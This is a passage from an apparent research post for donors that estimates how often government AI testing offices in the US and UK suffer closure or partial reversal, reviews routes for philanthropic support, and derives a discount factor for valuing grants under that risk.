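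They tested these ideas on 398 agencies from Lewis's data, excluding temporary ones. The results support the idea that the risk of closure rises and then falls as an agency ages. The risk peaks at about five years in a simple graph, and between the second year and the twelfth in their other models. In the model that assumes least about the effect of age, the odds of closure in the fifth year are about twice those in the first and about two and a half times those in the ninth.

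All five AI offices opened between November 2023 and November 2024, so they are in their third or fourth year. The US center will be in its sixth year when the next president takes office in January 2029. If AI offices behave like other agencies, its risk of being closed will still be fairly high then.

Carpenter and Lewis also compared agencies by how they began. Agencies created by departmental order, as the US center was, had about 30% lower odds of closure than those created by executive order, but about twice the odds of those created by statute. Statutory agencies may close less often partly because members of Congress are more likely to agree on an agency with broad support.

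More surprisingly, they found that agencies were less likely to close when the budget deficit was large. They attribute this to the upfront costs of closing an agency, for severance pay, relocation and moving its duties elsewhere. An office may therefore be somewhat safer in a government with large deficits, but today's American deficits are far bigger than any in their data. The recent cuts at NIST also show that a government can shrink an agency's staff without paying to close it.

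### Programs and policies

Programs and the agencies that run them can outlive each other, so Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) followed federal domestic programs that began between 1971 and 2003. They found that the party makeup of Congress strongly affected how long programs lasted and how much money they received. The political scientist Eric Patashnik said in an interview with the Niskanen Center that their study found a program has a 4 to 5% chance of dying or changing form in each of its first ten years. This is close to Lewis's figure for agencies, but it includes changes of form, which are more common and often less serious than closure.

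The economist Zach Freitas-Groff found much greater persistence when he studied policies rather than organizations. He collected more than 800 state policies that American voters had approved or rejected since 1900 by no more than 2.5 percentage points. Chance largely decides votes that close, so the two groups of policies should otherwise be alike. A century later, just under 80% of the approved policies were in force, compared with just under 40% of the rejected ones, which had become law in some other way. The gap was more than 40 percentage points after both 20 and 40 years.

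His preferred explanation is that people stop paying attention after a vote, and few politicians want to reopen the issue. He found less persistence among policies that attracted more interest, and AI is attracting more interest every year. His results also concern whether a policy is in force, which for an AI office would mean only that the office still exists. They give good reason to doubt that governments reverse most of what their predecessors do, but they don't justify assuming that a testing office will keep its evaluators for decades.

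### Why some agencies and reforms last

Terry Moe, a political scientist, argued in 1989 that much of an agency's weakness is deliberate. A new agency usually needs votes from people who do not want it, and they can demand a design that weakens it. Its supporters know they will lose power one day, so they add rigid rules to constrain whoever comes next. The result can be an agency that neither side would have designed if free to choose.

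The US center avoided this bargaining because the Commerce Department created it without asking Congress. That kept opponents from weakening the original design, but it also kept supporters from protecting it. A statute would bring the bargaining back. Moe's theory would explain the confidentiality clause in the current House bill, for example, as a concession to win the industry's agreement, though the sponsors may simply have wanted companies to share information freely.

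Lewis's book *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003) finds that agencies tend to last longer when they are insulated from presidential control. Congress can insulate an agency by placing it outside the departments, putting a commission in charge, giving its leaders fixed terms or requiring seats for both parties. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004) considers what this means for presidents. If the agencies that survive are the ones presidents control least, each new president inherits a government that is harder to direct.

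None of the five AI offices has much insulation. Each is a small unit whose leaders depend on ministers, officials or a larger host organization, so Lewis's finding gives little reason to expect them to last. Insulation from a president also does not protect an agency from Congress, which closed the Office of Technology Assessment despite its bipartisan board.

Patashnik puts less weight on design and more on what happens after a reform passes. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), he argued that a reform lasts when people reorganize their lives or businesses around it and would lose if it went away. Airline deregulation survived partly because airlines had built new route networks that they could not easily undo. The 1986 tax reform, which closed many loopholes, eroded because its benefits were spread thinly over the public while particular industries wanted their loopholes back.

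A testing office produces mostly the second kind of benefit. If it helps prevent a disaster, nobody can point to the people it saved. Its most obvious beneficiaries are the developers, who get free advice from evaluators with access to classified information, and the officials who read its findings. Developers will defend an office that finds flaws quietly but have less reason to defend one whose reports embarrass them. Patashnik's argument would therefore favor work that outsiders come to rely on every day, such as the UK institute's Inspect software, which other evaluators already use.

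### A yearly hazard for a new office

These studies can be used to estimate the hazard of closure for a small, new office without a statute. Lewis's average is 3.9% a year. Agencies with a statute account for about half the years in the data and face about half the hazard of agencies without one, so the latter must average about 5.2%. The estimates in Carpenter and Lewis imply that the hazard in an agency's first five years is roughly 30% above the average for all ages, which gives about 7% a year for a new office without a statute.

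The figure varies with the political situation. A president from another party governed in 46% of the agency-years, and one party controlled both the presidency and Congress in 36%. Applying Lewis's multipliers while keeping the overall average at 7% gives four estimates.

| | Divided government | One party controls the presidency and Congress |
|---|---|---|
| President from the founding party | 4% | 8% |
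| President from another party | 7% | 13% |

A defensible estimate of the chance of closure is therefore 4 to 13% a year. The US center has been in the table's highest-risk cell since January 2025. The table applies less well to Britain, where the prime minister's party normally controls the House of Commons and ministers seldom need anyone else's agreement to close an office.

The calculation is rough because it multiplies effects as if they were independent and applies averages from the second half of the twentieth century to a new kind of office. The true hazard could be higher, because Lewis left out the smallest offices. It could also be lower, because he counted some reorganizations as endings and because governments now want more AI testing than they did when these offices opened.

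The offices' own record is too short to show how likely they are to be closed. They have existed for a combined total of about 13 years without a closure. If the annual risk of closure were 7%, the chance of such a record would be 38%, and at 13% it would still be about one in six. Only an annual risk of about 20% or more looks hard to reconcile with the record so far.

### Partial losses are more common

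A closure rate of 7% would understate how often offices lose capacity. In Lewis's data, an agency that stays open with a new name and a narrower mandate counts as ended only if it has also moved. The US center stayed in NIST, so its 2025 changes would not count as an ending. A halt to publication or the loss of a director would not count either.

Carpenter and Lewis recognize the problem but leave out agencies that budget cuts have made ineffective, arguing that such cases are rare and that deep cuts often come before a formal closure anyway. That may be true of agencies too weakened to function, but it is less convincing for ordinary partial losses, which two of the five AI offices suffered within their first two years.

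Large laws can also lose important parts while remaining in force, so checking only whether a law is still in force can miss these losses. Scheffler (2024) shows that Congress and the courts repealed or cut back several of the most consequential provisions of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law. Some never took effect, and others disappeared with very little public attention.

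An office's place in government also matters, even if its functions stay the same. Lewis argues that an agency's location within government and its closeness to the White House help determine the policies it carries out. In October 2026, Reuters described a plan under which three of the center's senior officials would report to the White House. By Lewis's reasoning, this would be a real change in the center, though it would not appear in closure statistics.

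The AI cases give a rough estimate of how often an AI office suffers a reversal, partial or complete. The UK institute had its first in February 2025, when it lost its work on bias, and the US center had its first that June. The other three offices have had none that is publicly known. Counting only the time before each office's first reversal, that is two reversals in nearly ten years of combined operation, or about 20% a year. A donor who cares only about dangerous capabilities might leave out the British loss, which would make it one reversal in just under 12 years, or about 9% a year.

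A reasonable working range is therefore 10 to 20% a year for a first reversal of any kind, including closure. The evidence is thin, because two events in ten years are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to well over 50% a year, and some losses may never have become public. The range excludes repeated losses at the same office, such as the US center losing its public role a year after the government narrowed its mandate.

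## What donors can pay for and what outlasts a reversal

If an AI office has a 10 to 20% chance each year of suffering its first reversal, a donor has reason to consider what would outlast it. Software and trained people can stay useful after a president or minister loses interest in the office, but a budget increase ends when the legislature withdraws it.

### What US law allows

Donors can't freely add to a US agency's budget. Officials who receive money for the government must normally hand it to the Treasury, unless a law lets their agency keep it. Agencies also can't accept most unpaid work, and it is a crime for an outsider to supplement a federal employee's salary. The commerce secretary can legally accept gifts that help the department's work, but he can also turn them down, and a gift from anyone with a stake in AI policy would look like a conflict of interest. Most private money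 therefore reaches the government indirectly.

| Route | What a donor can pay for | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Advocacy | Campaigns for budgets and laws | Private foundations pay heavy taxes on money they give for lobbying |
| Temporary assignment | The salary of an expert on loan from a nonprofit or university | Two years, with a possible extension of two more |
| Joint research agreement | Staff, equipment or money for a project with NIST | NIST can contribute staff and facilities but no money |
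| Grant to an independent group | Research, training, tests and software | The government need not use the results |

### Campaigns for budgets and laws

Advocacy has the most leverage because public budgets are much larger than grants. The White House's 2027 request would raise the US center's funding by about $18 million a year. If a $2 million campaign raised the chance of that increase by 10 percentage points, it would produce an expected $1.8 million in the first year alone. But campaigners can rarely show that they changed the odds.

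In July 2026 the advocacy group Public First Action announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). The choice of audience is sensible, since a Republican senator had objected to the halt in the center's reports weeks earlier. But the project covers AI safeguards in general, so it could succeed without helping the center.

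It also faces far larger spenders. AI companies, their executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The donors include OpenAI and Anthropic, which often want different laws, so the total doesn't measure opposition to government testing.

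A failed campaign can still leave behind bill text that legislators can reuse. The senators' bill on the center expired in January 2025, but its sponsors reintroduced it, and House members borrowed some of its text for their own draft.

### Fellows and borrowed experts

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with technical knowledge and places them in government offices and think tanks, usually for one or two years. It grew out of a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, whose foundation is Good Ventures. The fellowship's 2022 class cost $2,869,940, according to Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*. Open Philanthropy's list of that class's placements includes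 a Senate subcommittee, the Defense Department and the Brookings Institution.

Some of these people stayed in government. The Senate Commerce Committee gave its Horizon fellow a full-time job. Another fellow, a data scientist, studied export controls at the Commerce Department and was then offered the chance to stay in government, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. That November 2025 article reported placements in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices and in the White House. Horizon has also outlasted the change of president. In 2026 it was recruiting people who could start by August 2027, according to a Rutgers University notice.

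Horizon says that more than 90% of its former fellows have moved into full-time policy and government roles (Binghamton University, *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, 2026). This is good retention, but "policy" can include think tanks, so the share in government may be much lower. Most known placements are also in policy work. A fellow in Congress can defend the center's budget or improve a bill but won't add to the number of people who can test a model. The same is true of TechCongress, another program that places technologists in congressional offices.

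The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 could do more for testing. It lets a federal agency borrow an expert from a university or eligible nonprofit, which can keep paying all or part of the salary. Horizon has used the Act for its placements. Borrowed experts can keep a higher salary from their home institution, which helps with pay, one of the center's main recruiting problems. New PhDs at AI companies frequently receive twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers receive at least five times the cap, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. AI companies can't lend staff under the Act because it doesn't cover businesses.

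Borrowed experts keep their skills and usually have a job to return to if an agency sends them home. They would not have been on NIST's list of probationary employees in February 2025, because they remain employees of their home organization. But the agency can end the assignment at any time, so the Act protects the expert's career better than it protects the office. It also would not have protected Collin Burns, who lost the director's job, reportedly in part because of his history at Anthropic.

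A few public job moves suggest that senior people tend to stay in AI. Elizabeth Kelly, the US center's first director, joined Anthropic. Conrad Stosz, who had led the center's policy work, went to Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI models. Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer, became the prime minister's AI adviser in 2025, which kept her knowledge in government. These moves are weak evidence about the engineers who ran the tests, and NIST has not published a record of where its former evaluators work.

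The public can lose the use of government evaluators' skills even when they stay in the field. An evaluator who joins an AI developer may make its models safer but can no longer give the government an independent opinion of them. Donors can reduce this loss by funding nonprofit jobs for people who leave government. A later administration could then hire them back.

### Shared research funds

British departments can work more directly with donors. In July 2025 the UK institute launched the Alignment Project, its fund for outside alignment research, with £15 million (about $20 million). Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's yearly spending on technical alignment research at around $12 million. Open Philanthropy helps fund Transformer.

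Companies, other governments and philanthropic groups such as Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures joined the fund. The UK government said donors could contribute research grants, computing credits or venture capital. Amazon's cloud division offered up to £5 million in credits. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that by February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had chosen 60 projects in eight countries. The average grant was about £450,000.

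The government promised a second round for that summer, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* later said a similar program was "unlikely" in 2026. It gave no reason. The institute still expected to offer other academic grants. A donor who had counted on another round would have been disappointed, even though no government had fallen and the institute's budget was growing.

The first 60 projects are better protected, because the researchers work mostly outside the institute and could continue if it closed. The researchers would lose the advice its staff can provide, though, and the institute would lose scientists who might help it interpret a strange result. Most of the benefit would also be new knowledge about alignment, which would not by itself enable a government to test a model.

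American agencies can share research costs too. Scale AI's chemistry test came from a cooperative research and development agreement, under which a private partner and a federal laboratory work together. A nonprofit can also sign one. Max Fenkell, the company's head of policy, told FedScoop that Scale could repeat the exercise in any field the government cared about. He also said the questions had to stay private so that models could not learn them in advance. Keeping them private makes the test more reliable, but if the center closed, other evaluators would probably need Scale's permission to use it.

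### Inspect and outside evaluators

Inspect, the UK institute's testing software, is much easier to save because anyone can download it. The institute released it in May 2024 under the MIT license, which lets people copy, change and sell the code. An evaluator supplies tasks, a scoring rule, and a method for the model to attempt the tasks, such as using a web browser or running programs on a sealed-off computer. Inspect runs the test and records each step, so another evaluator can see whether a model failed because the task was too hard or because the software broke.

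The institute can't take back the copies that American and other evaluators already use. Outside programmers have also contributed to Inspect Evals, a public collection of ready-made tests that the institute built with the nonprofit Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute.

British taxpayers paid for Inspect, but donors could maintain it if the institute stopped. Three engineers would cost $900,000 a year at NIST's average spending of $300,000 per employee. They would need to update Inspect as developers changed how their models connect to other software. They could not replace the institute's confidential tests or its early access to models, so a donor would preserve the part that is easiest to move but not most of the institute's value.

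Independent evaluators can preserve more of the expertise. The nonprofit METR, for example, received about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which pools money from large donors. Governments already draw on such groups. In 2023 the British taskforce that became the UK institute partnered with ARC Evals, METR's predecessor. METR kept working through both renamings of the US center, and an American president can't change its mandate. But it depends on developers for access to their models and normally can't use classified information.

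Donor money may also be a temporary solution. In a proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh described a clearinghouse that would pay accredited auditors from voluntary fees from AI companies. Philanthropists could help these auditors get started before the fees arrived, but companies could stop paying if they disliked the results.

### A foundation for NIST

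Congress could also authorize a nonprofit foundation to raise private money for NIST. House members proposed one in 2024, but their bill expired with that Congress. The Federation of American Scientists thinks such a foundation could run fellowships and bring in flexible funding but could not provide large, lasting technical capacity.

The CDC Foundation, which supports the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), has raised more than $2 billion since it opened in 1995. In 2025 the Trump administration still announced plans to cut about 2,400 CDC jobs. The foundation could continue its own projects, but it could not replace thousands of public employees or give orders to the agency.

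The federation prefers a national AI laboratory run by an outside organization under a government contract. The laboratory could pay better than NIST, and a small version would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Recent laboratories of this kind took about 18 months to set up. Donors could help design the new one, but Congress would have to appropriate most of the money through the same budget process that funds the US center.

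### Does donor money provoke reversals?

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funders had a policy interest. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Other critics worried more about the fellows' ideas. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on existential danger would distract Congress from harms such as bias and misinformation.

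Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the program did not pursue particular policies, choose fellows for their belief in long-term risks or direct them to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said the organization had no active role in choosing or placing the fellows. He denied that money was the motive and argued that rules on the most powerful models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than smaller developers. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his Anthropic investment into philanthropy.

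The defense is only partly convincing. Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also welcomed people with other views. Zwetsloot argued more convincingly that government offices lacked permanent technical staff and needed help to keep corporate lobbyists from overpowering them. He hoped programs like his would one day be unnecessary.

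This money could also lead governments to cut their AI offices. Donor ties caused trouble for NIST in December 2023, when leaders of both parties on the House Science Committee criticized its plans to fund outside AI safety research without an open competition. One likely recipient was RAND, a think tank to which Open Philanthropy had given more than $15 million that year. But the same committee voted unanimously in 2026 to write the center into law, which suggests that donor ties had not permanently turned its members against the center.

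The attacks became harsher in September 2026. Many AI safety donors and researchers have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" (Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and one of his deputies also criticized the movement. The center had already lost two directors and stopped most of its public reports, so these statements can't have caused either, though officials may have held the same views earlier.

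Burns's removal is the best evidence that donor ties do harm, but the reported objection was to his past employer, and refusing a philanthropic grant would not have removed it. Britain is evidence against the strongest version of the claim, because three prime ministers have supported the UK institute even though Politico in 2023 described researchers tied to effective altruism as largely dominating British efforts to regulate advanced AI. Donor ties seem most dangerous when the people in power already dislike the donors or their cause.

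A wider group of donors could reduce that danger, but only if the public can see who they are. Horizon received $30.1 million in recorded grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Good Ventures gave 39% of it. Another 47% came from the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money from many donors, so the total doesn't show whose money it was. In 2023, David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, called for full disclosure, which the longer list of funders doesn't provide.

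### What major funders have done since 2025

Coefficient Giving has become more involved in American policy despite the attacks. In January 2026, it closed an open call for AI governance proposals, including proposals on testing models and on training people in government. It still expected its giving in the field to keep growing that year. It moved staff time from the open call to finding important gaps itself, according to its *Request for Proposals*.

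In July, Coefficient Giving hired Caleb Watney, co-founder of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, as its first managing director of public policy. He began building a separate team for US AI policy. In *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), he wrote that AI would require "wise, capable institutions", many of which did not yet exist, and that philanthropy had a critical role in cultivating them. The announcement commits no particular sum to the US center or any other government testing office.

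Two other funders, Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures, offered around $10 million in 2026 for work on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* mentions that these countries could be independent evaluators and sources of talent and state capacity. Spreading money across countries makes sense because one election is less likely to undo everything it pays for. But the dispute over Mythos 5.1 showed that the US government can disrupt testing in London too.

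Grant length may matter as much as location. Coefficient Giving usually prefers to start with grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, then consider renewing them. A two-year grant that begins in January 2027 would end just as the next American president takes office, when a group might most need money to hire departing evaluators or keep their software running.

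## How far reversal risk should discount the value of funding

A grant that helps a government test AI models is worth less if that government may later close the testing office, drive out its staff or hide its results. The *discount factor* is the grant's expected value divided by the value it would have if no reversal could happen, so a factor of 0.8 means the risk removes a fifth of the value.

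### The formula

Suppose a grant produces a benefit b, such as ten extra tests of unreleased models, in each year that the office keeps its full capacity. Ten tests could matter more in 2028 than in 2034, so each year t gets an importance weight, wₜ. With no risk of reversal, the grant is worth the sum of wₜ × b over all its years.

Let hₜ be the hazard of a first reversal in year t. The office gets through the first year intact with probability 1 − h₁, and through the first two with probability (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂). Multiplying the factors 1 − h for every year up to and including t gives the survival probability, Sₜ.

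Some of the benefit may continue after a reversal. The retained fraction, r, is 0 if nothing continues. It is negative if the capacity then does harm, for example if evaluators whom a donor helped recruit have to argue against useful safety rules abroad. In year t the donor gets the full benefit with probability Sₜ and the fraction r of it with probability 1 − Sₜ. Adding up the years gives the grant's expected value, V:

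V = Σ wₜ b [Sₜ + r(1 − Sₜ)]

Dividing V by the value without risk, Σ wₜ b, gives the discount factor, D. The benefit b cancels, so a donor can estimate the factor without knowing what a test is worth. If A is the average of the survival probabilities, weighted by importance, the result is

D = A + r(1 − A)

The share of value lost, 1 − D, equals (1 − r)(1 − A). Halving the damage from a reversal therefore helps as much as halving the expected share of important time that the office spends damaged.

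### An illustrative eight-year grant

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A donor makes a grant in January 2027 that should produce equally valuable benefits in each of eight years. The hazard of reversal is 5% in most years but 30% in years 3 and 7, because presidential terms begin in January 2029 and January 2033. The same eight-year risk spread evenly would be about 12% a year, within the 10 to 20% range that the AI offices' record suggests for a first reversal of any kind.

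| Year | Hazard | Survival probability | Expected share of benefit if r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 5% | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 30% | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 5% | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 5% | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| 7 | 30% | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 5% | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| Average | | 0.62 | 0.77 |

If none of the benefit continues after a reversal (r = 0), the discount factor is 0.62. It rises to 0.77 if 40% continues (r = 0.4) and falls to 0.54 if r is −0.2. The office has a 36% chance of getting through all eight years intact, but using that figure as the discount factor would be far too pessimistic, because the grant produces its full benefit in every year before a reversal.

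Some details of the setup have only a modest effect on the discount. In the table, a reversal eliminates all the value from the year in which it happens. If reversals come halfway through the year on average, the factor with r = 0 rises from 0.62 to 0.66. A later government might also rebuild what an earlier one cut. If there is a 10% chance of that in each year after a reversal, the factor rises to 0.68, though whoever pays for the rebuilding deserves some of the credit.

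An office can also suffer several losses in a row, as the US center did. If each reversal removes 30% of the remaining benefit, the factor is 0.87, compared with 0.89 if only the first reversal counted.

### Which years matter

With the same hazards, if only the first three years matter, the factor is 0.83 when r = 0 and 0.90 when r = 0.4. If only the last three years matter, it is 0.43 and 0.66 respectively. A donor who expects AI to become extremely capable within a few years should therefore discount the funding less than one who expects the decisive tests to come in the 2030s.

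A milder discount does not make the grant more valuable. With equal weights and r = 0, the expected value is about 2.5b for the first three years and about 4.9b for all eight. Short timelines strengthen the case for a grant only if they make the early years more important, as well as making the later years less important.

The research group Forethought's rough note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) helps with choosing the weights. It compares three possible dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. For each date, a donor should ask how likely it is and how much difference the money would make in that case. A grant that starts in January 2027 has one year to work before the earliest date. The discount factor for that year is 0.95, so reversal risk hardly matters. By the end of 2035, the office would have gone through two more presidential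 transitions.

Forethought concludes that people who can work directly on preventing an AI takeover have the most leverage if timelines are short, but that money probably does more if timelines are somewhat longer, because new projects need time to grow. Donors therefore can't assume that only the next three years count. If a donor gives equal total weight to a world where only the first three years matter and one where all eight matter equally, their factor is 0.72 with r = 0.

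Slow projects face more political risk because their benefits come later. Suppose a training program produces nothing for two years while its fellows learn the work, then produces equal benefits each year from year 3 to year 8. Its factor is 0.51, compared with 0.62 for a grant that produces benefits from the first day, although both depend on the same office.

### Timing grants around elections

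The discount also depends on when a risky year falls within a grant. Over four years with r = 0, if one year has a 30% risk of reversal and the others have 5%, the factor is 0.65 when the risky year comes first and 0.83 when it comes last. The factor is lower in the first case because a reversal in the first year loses all four years of benefits instead of only the last. A grant that begins as a new president takes office is therefore the most exposed to reversal risk.

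Donors may still do better to fund now than to wait for politics to settle. A four-year grant starting in January 2027 meets the 2029 transition in its third year and has a factor of 0.77. If the donor waits until January 2030 and the office is still intact, the factor is 0.83, about 7% better, and the donor earns interest in the meantime. But waiting replaces tests in 2027, 2028 and 2029 with tests in 2031, 2032 and 2033. If the importance of testing is falling even moderately, the donor loses by waiting.

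Models of how fast AI safety donors should spend disagree. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) tentatively concluded that donors together should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%, compared with an actual rate they put at 3% or less. In the model behind *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best rate never exceeds 5%, even when advanced AI arrives soon, although the post includes a warning that the model is wrong. Neither result shows whether a particular grant should wait for an election, but the gain from waiting out a transition is too small to justify a delay by itself.

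Paying in installments often protects a donor better than waiting. If the donor in the eight-year example pays at the start of each year and stops after a reversal, the expected number of payments falls from 8 to about 5.6, and the donor can spend the money left over elsewhere. Each payment buys an average of 0.89 of a year's undamaged benefit, compared with 0.62 if the donor pays everything up front.

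Paying in installments also has drawbacks. An evaluator may turn down a job with only one year of funding, and a half-built test is unlikely to work. *All In* (Ackva, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents the view of climate donors at Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises entrepreneurs on giving, that foundations can be too cautious. It criticizes making a small first grant, waiting a few years for results and only then deciding on a larger one, because this is too slow for urgent problems. A long commitment that the donor can end after a defined event, such as the loss of access to unreleased models, would avoid some of this delay and still limit the donor's losses.

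The advice about elections depends on reversal being more likely when a new leader takes office, but the US center's worst losses came in 2026, in the middle of a presidential term. If the same eight-year risk were spread evenly, no time to start would be especially safe. The eight-year factor would change only slightly, from 0.62 to 0.59, but the factor for the first three years would drop from 0.83 to 0.78.

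### How Founders Pledge discounts policy gains

Donors to other causes have made similar calculations. Founders Pledge's *Methodological Appendix* (2025) estimates the odds of reversal for American climate policy. Rules that an administration can make alone and policies that need a simple majority in Congress have a 50% chance of reversal in each four-year term. Policies that need 60% of the votes, usually because of the Senate's filibuster, have a 10% chance. The appendix presents these figures as broad generalizations rather than precise probabilities.

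Spread over four years, the 50% figure works out to a risk of about 16% a year, and the 10% figure to less than 3%. The 16% is within the working range for AI offices, which is mildly reassuring because the two estimates come from different fields and methods.

For the illustrative AI grant, a 50% chance that the office loses everything at the start of each presidential term, with no risk in between, gives a discount factor of 0.56. A 10% chance gives 0.90. The US center, which has no statute, currently belongs in the riskier class. If the center gained a statute, a factor of 0.90 would overstate its value, because the 10% figure is the chance of repeal, and most of the center's losses so far could have happened without a repeal.

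The climate estimates also show why a donor should ask which benefits a reversal would stop. In one worked example, a policy reduces emissions by 3.00 units over a decade if it lasts. With a 10% chance of reversal each term, the expected total is 2.84, a discount factor of 0.95. Founders Pledge assumes that clean power plants built under the policy keep running after its repeal, so only the growth in benefits stops. If all the benefits stopped on repeal, the expected total would be about 2.61 and the factor 0.87.

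Some of what an AI office produces, such as trained evaluators and free testing software, resembles those power plants. But the office also tests particular models before release, and that testing stops as soon as the office loses access. Tests also go out of date as models improve, much faster than power plants do. A donor who applied the power-plant assumption to the whole office would make the discount too small.

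The odds of reversal may fall over time. According to the appendix, a policy that survives two administrations may become settled law. Adding this assumption to several of the models usually raised the estimated effects by less than 10%, and by 13% at most. AI offices might also become less vulnerable to reversal as they age, but most of the benefits of a grant made now would come before that happened.

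The least cautious assumption in the appendix was about government capacity, the subject closest to AI testing. It was that no later administration would undo improvements in the Energy Department's efficiency, which amounts to a discount factor of 1. Ackva and colleagues recommended that donors support such improvements, especially reforms that could last across administrations.

Ten months later, the same lead authors were much gloomier. In *Robust to Risk*, Ackva, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a "systematic degradation" of the department's capabilities and the withdrawal of money that Congress had already approved. Republican senators had defended the department's innovation budget against cuts in Trump's first term, and the authors admit that the changes in 2025 were more extreme than they had expected. This is one forecast about one department, but the forecasters had studied the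 subject closely and published their assumptions only months before. For donors to AI offices, it is a warning that a government's earlier restraint may be a poor guide to its later behavior.

### Other grants have risks too

A factor of 0.62 is a reason to reject a grant only if the money could do more elsewhere. Suppose the alternative is an independent testing group with a 5% chance each year of losing its funding or its access to models. If nothing is left after a failure, its factor over eight years is 0.80. Dividing 0.62 by 0.80 gives 0.77, so the independent group is the better choice only if it would produce more than 77% as much benefit per dollar as the government grant before either is discounted. It might not, because it normally can't use classified information.

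Spreading money across countries helps less if the same event can damage several offices. Founders Pledge's *Our preparations for & responses to the 2024 US Elections* warns climate donors that the harm from an American election tends to spread to other regions, partly through weaker international cooperation, so donors can easily overrate work abroad. The AI offices are similarly linked because the UK institute needs American models.

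Such a link makes it more likely that both grants fail together, though it does not change the expected value of either one on its own. This matters if the second office is most useful when the first has stopped working. A donor who funds the UK institute partly as a backup for the US center should therefore estimate how likely the institute is to keep its access to models in years when the US administration is hostile, because an average over all years would be too optimistic.

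### Discounting twice

Some estimates of a grant's value already include reversals. For example, the Horizon Institute reports where its former fellows have ended up, and some of them went through the staff cuts of 2025. If a donor values a fellowship by how many past fellows still work in government several years later, that figure already excludes the people whom a hostile administration drove out. Multiplying it by the illustrative factor of 0.62 would discount for reversals twice and leave only 0.38 of the value.

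The overlap is usually partial. A three-year record includes any reversals from those years but none from the next five, so the donor should discount only the later years. A donor can also discount too little. The UK institute has so far lost little, so an estimate based on its current work includes almost no reversal risk and needs the full discount.

Long-run evidence on the returns to policy grants would avoid the problem, because it would already include failures and repeals. *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy* reports that Coefficient Giving asked several scholars for studies covering many attempts to change policy and concluded that it was unlikely to find any. The most impressive claims of success were generally the hardest to check. A donor therefore has to base most estimates on assumptions about a particular grant, and should write down whether each estimate already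 allows for reversals.

### Budgets can grow

The formula includes only losses, but governments also expand offices they value. If the yearly benefit in the example grows by 10% a year while the office stays intact, then with r = 0 the expected value rises from 0.62 to 0.82 of what a constant benefit would be worth without risk. An estimate that allows for cuts but not growth therefore tends to undervalue the grant.

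Donors should count only the growth that their money helped cause. Britain, for example, would probably have given its institute the extra £120 million even if a particular donor had not paid for a fellow or a piece of software. The expansion also uses public money that the government could have spent on something else. The case for counting growth is strongest for early grants that give an office something to show ministers before they set its budget.

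Growth and reversal can both depend on how dangerous AI turns out to be. Imagine two equally likely futures, a calm one where testing has a weight of 1 and an alarming one where it has a weight of 3. The office's average survival probability is 0.8 in one and 0.4 in the other. If it survives better in the alarming future, the discount factor with r = 0 is 0.7. If alarm leads officials to take its work away, the factor is 0.5. A donor who ignored the connection would calculate 0.6 in both cases. There is evidence for both cases, since in 2026 the same alarm helped the UK institute and hurt the US center.

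### Who else would have paid

A grant's value also depends on what would have happened without it. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, give a general way to include this. They divide the value of a change into three factors. *Significance* is the value that each extra unit of time adds. *Persistence* is how long the thing lasts, given the decision. *Contingency* is the share of that time that depends on the decision. Multiplying the three gives the value added:

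value added = significance × persistence × contingency

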